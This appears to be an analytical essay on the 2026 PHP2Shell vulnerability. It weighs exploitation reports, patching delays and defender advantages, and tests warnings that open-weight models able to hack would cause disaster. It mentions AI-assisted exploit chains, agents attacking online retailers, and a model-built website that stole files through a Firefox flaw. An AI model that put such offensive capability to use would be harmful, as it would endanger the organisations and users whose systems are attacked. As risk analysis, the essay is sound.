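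*PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that a Dutch research lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, 171 of which sent attack code. A researcher at Perplexity had seen 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to exploit.

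The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a real attack in which a suspected China-linked attacker used an AI-assisted exploit chain. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) counts 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries, apparently from the same attack.

An earlier report, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), linked PHP2Shell to an intrusion at a European government body, with "signs of agentic AI use". This seems to be the case that Unit 42, a threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, revised on 25 October to say it could not confirm that the intruder had got in through either PHP flaw.

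| Event | Who was responsible | Evidence that they used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP flaws | Defenders | OpenAI named the model that Calif used for one flaw |
| Millions of attempts on PHP servers | Mostly unidentified | Presumption |
| Intrusion at a European government body | Unidentified attacker, possibly not through PHP | "Signs" of an AI agent |
| Intrusion at a US government-linked network | Suspected China-linked attacker | The Hacker News calls the exploit chain AI-assisted |

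In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. The lack of mass break-ins by late October doesn't settle this, because the warnings may have prevented some, for example by prompting companies to take their servers offline on 21 October and fix them before reconnecting.

### From a flaw to a victim

To cause harm with a flaw, an attacker must turn it into an exploit that works on real systems, find a target that still has the flaw, and get the exploit to it. The attacker must then get through the later stages of the intrusion and profit from it before defenders intervene. SC Media UK quotes Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, who distinguishes between many attempts, an exploit that works on one server, and an exploit that works across many configurations. Evidence from the decoy servers established that an exploit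 worked on one server. The security company Trail of Bits reportedly had an exploit that worked on standard configurations but had not released it.

Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a website that exploited a browser flaw and could steal files from anyone who visited it with Firefox. A criminal using such a site would still have to get people to visit it.

AI can speed up many of these steps, but the slowest step limits the number of victims. If each victim takes a week, the gang that robbed Calder could attack only about 50 companies a year, even with an exploit that works on 5,000, unless it also got faster at searching networks, reading files and collecting money. The agents that attacked online retailers did much of that later work within hours, so they may be a better sign of future harm than the number of flaws researchers disclose.

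### Patching and faster defence

Companies must install a fix quickly to close a flaw before attackers exploit it. Suppose Calder's IT staff install fixes 14 days after they are published. If attackers need 20 days to turn a published fix into an exploit, Calder is safe from that exploit. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, Calder is exposed for 13 days, and halving its own delay to seven days would still leave it exposed for six. CISA's three-day deadline would have been too late for anyone attacked on the first day.

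Many systems take far longer to patch, and some will never get a fix. PHP's developers no longer support versions older than 8.2, and an analysis cited by Greig found at least 758,000 internet addresses running unsupported versions. Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the patch. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that remediation rates fell as exploitation rose, while Security Point Break reports that organisations were patching more. Both can be true if the number of flaws grew faster than the number of fixes installed.

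AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. A British government project used AI to search live official systems and found hundreds of possible problems, some critical. The NCSC thinks defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they control the systems and can change them, though it warns that they must invest to realise it. Sophos reports that AI can reduce hours of investigation to minutes, but a customer may then need to approve a change and wait for a maintenance window, which can take two days. Sophos also cites a survey in which 40 percent of security chiefs were using generative AI in their security work and only 6 percent had deployed agents.

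So the same discovery can make people with self-updating browsers safer and companies with unsupported web servers less safe. A national total could stay flat for some time while harm moves from the first group to the second.

### Did the predicted disaster arrive?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, used the release of GLM-5.3 to test earlier warnings about Mythos. In early October he argued that GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as Mythos, and that little seemed to have changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected that this would have led to more incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump.

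On 30 October, after the PHP disclosures, Lambert partly revised this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by his argument but admitted to being "nervous" about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software, and he gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still thought people would muddle through.

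Lambert was responding to strong warnings. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos", because attackers would have unknown flaws in nearly all software to exploit. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Some of Lambert's critics replied that the frontier AI community had never predicted a true disaster. Wiblin's statement is close to such a prediction, although Lambert considers Mowshowitz's version more reasonable.

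The critics have a good answer to his test, which is that defenders had a head start by the time GLM-5.3 came out. In April, hardly anyone had used a model as strong as Mythos to look for software flaws. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, Project Glasswing's participants had been searching for more than four months. If attackers had got Mythos in April, they could have started looking at the same time as the defenders. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release may therefore show that restricting Mythos worked.

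A month is also a short time for evidence to appear. Spies try to stay hidden, victims may take months to notice an intrusion, and Verizon's 2026 report covers breaches from 2025. GLM-5.3 was also weaker than the best closed models at writing exploits.

Lambert's argument still has some force. Finding flaws doesn't fix them, and many users are slow to install fixes, so attackers with GLM-5.3 still had plenty to exploit. Widespread outages after its release would reasonably have counted in favour of the warnings, so the lack of outages should count at least a little against them. The warnings are hard to test because none of the three quotations gives a date or a measure of damage. The best conclusion from September and early October is that a model of about this ability, released after months of defensive work, didn't cause an immediate and visible disaster. That is weaker evidence about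 the effects of an accidental release in April.

The October disclosures don't settle the dispute about open-weight models either. Calif found one of the PHP flaws with a closed model, and the attackers in an "AI-assisted" attack on a government-linked network could have used either kind. Lambert also mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, but he points out that thieves have robbed such companies for years, so attacks on them are a poor measure of new harm.

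A fairer test would name the model, the period and the harm in advance. It could predict how many organisations attackers will break into through newly found flaws in the six months after a release, or whether an attack will stop hospitals or banks from working in several countries at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, is closer to Mythos in ability than GLM-5.3 was, but defenders have also had longer to prepare. The NCSC's forecast of an unprecedented rise also covers the coming months, and the agency already has a baseline of about four nationally significant incidents a week.
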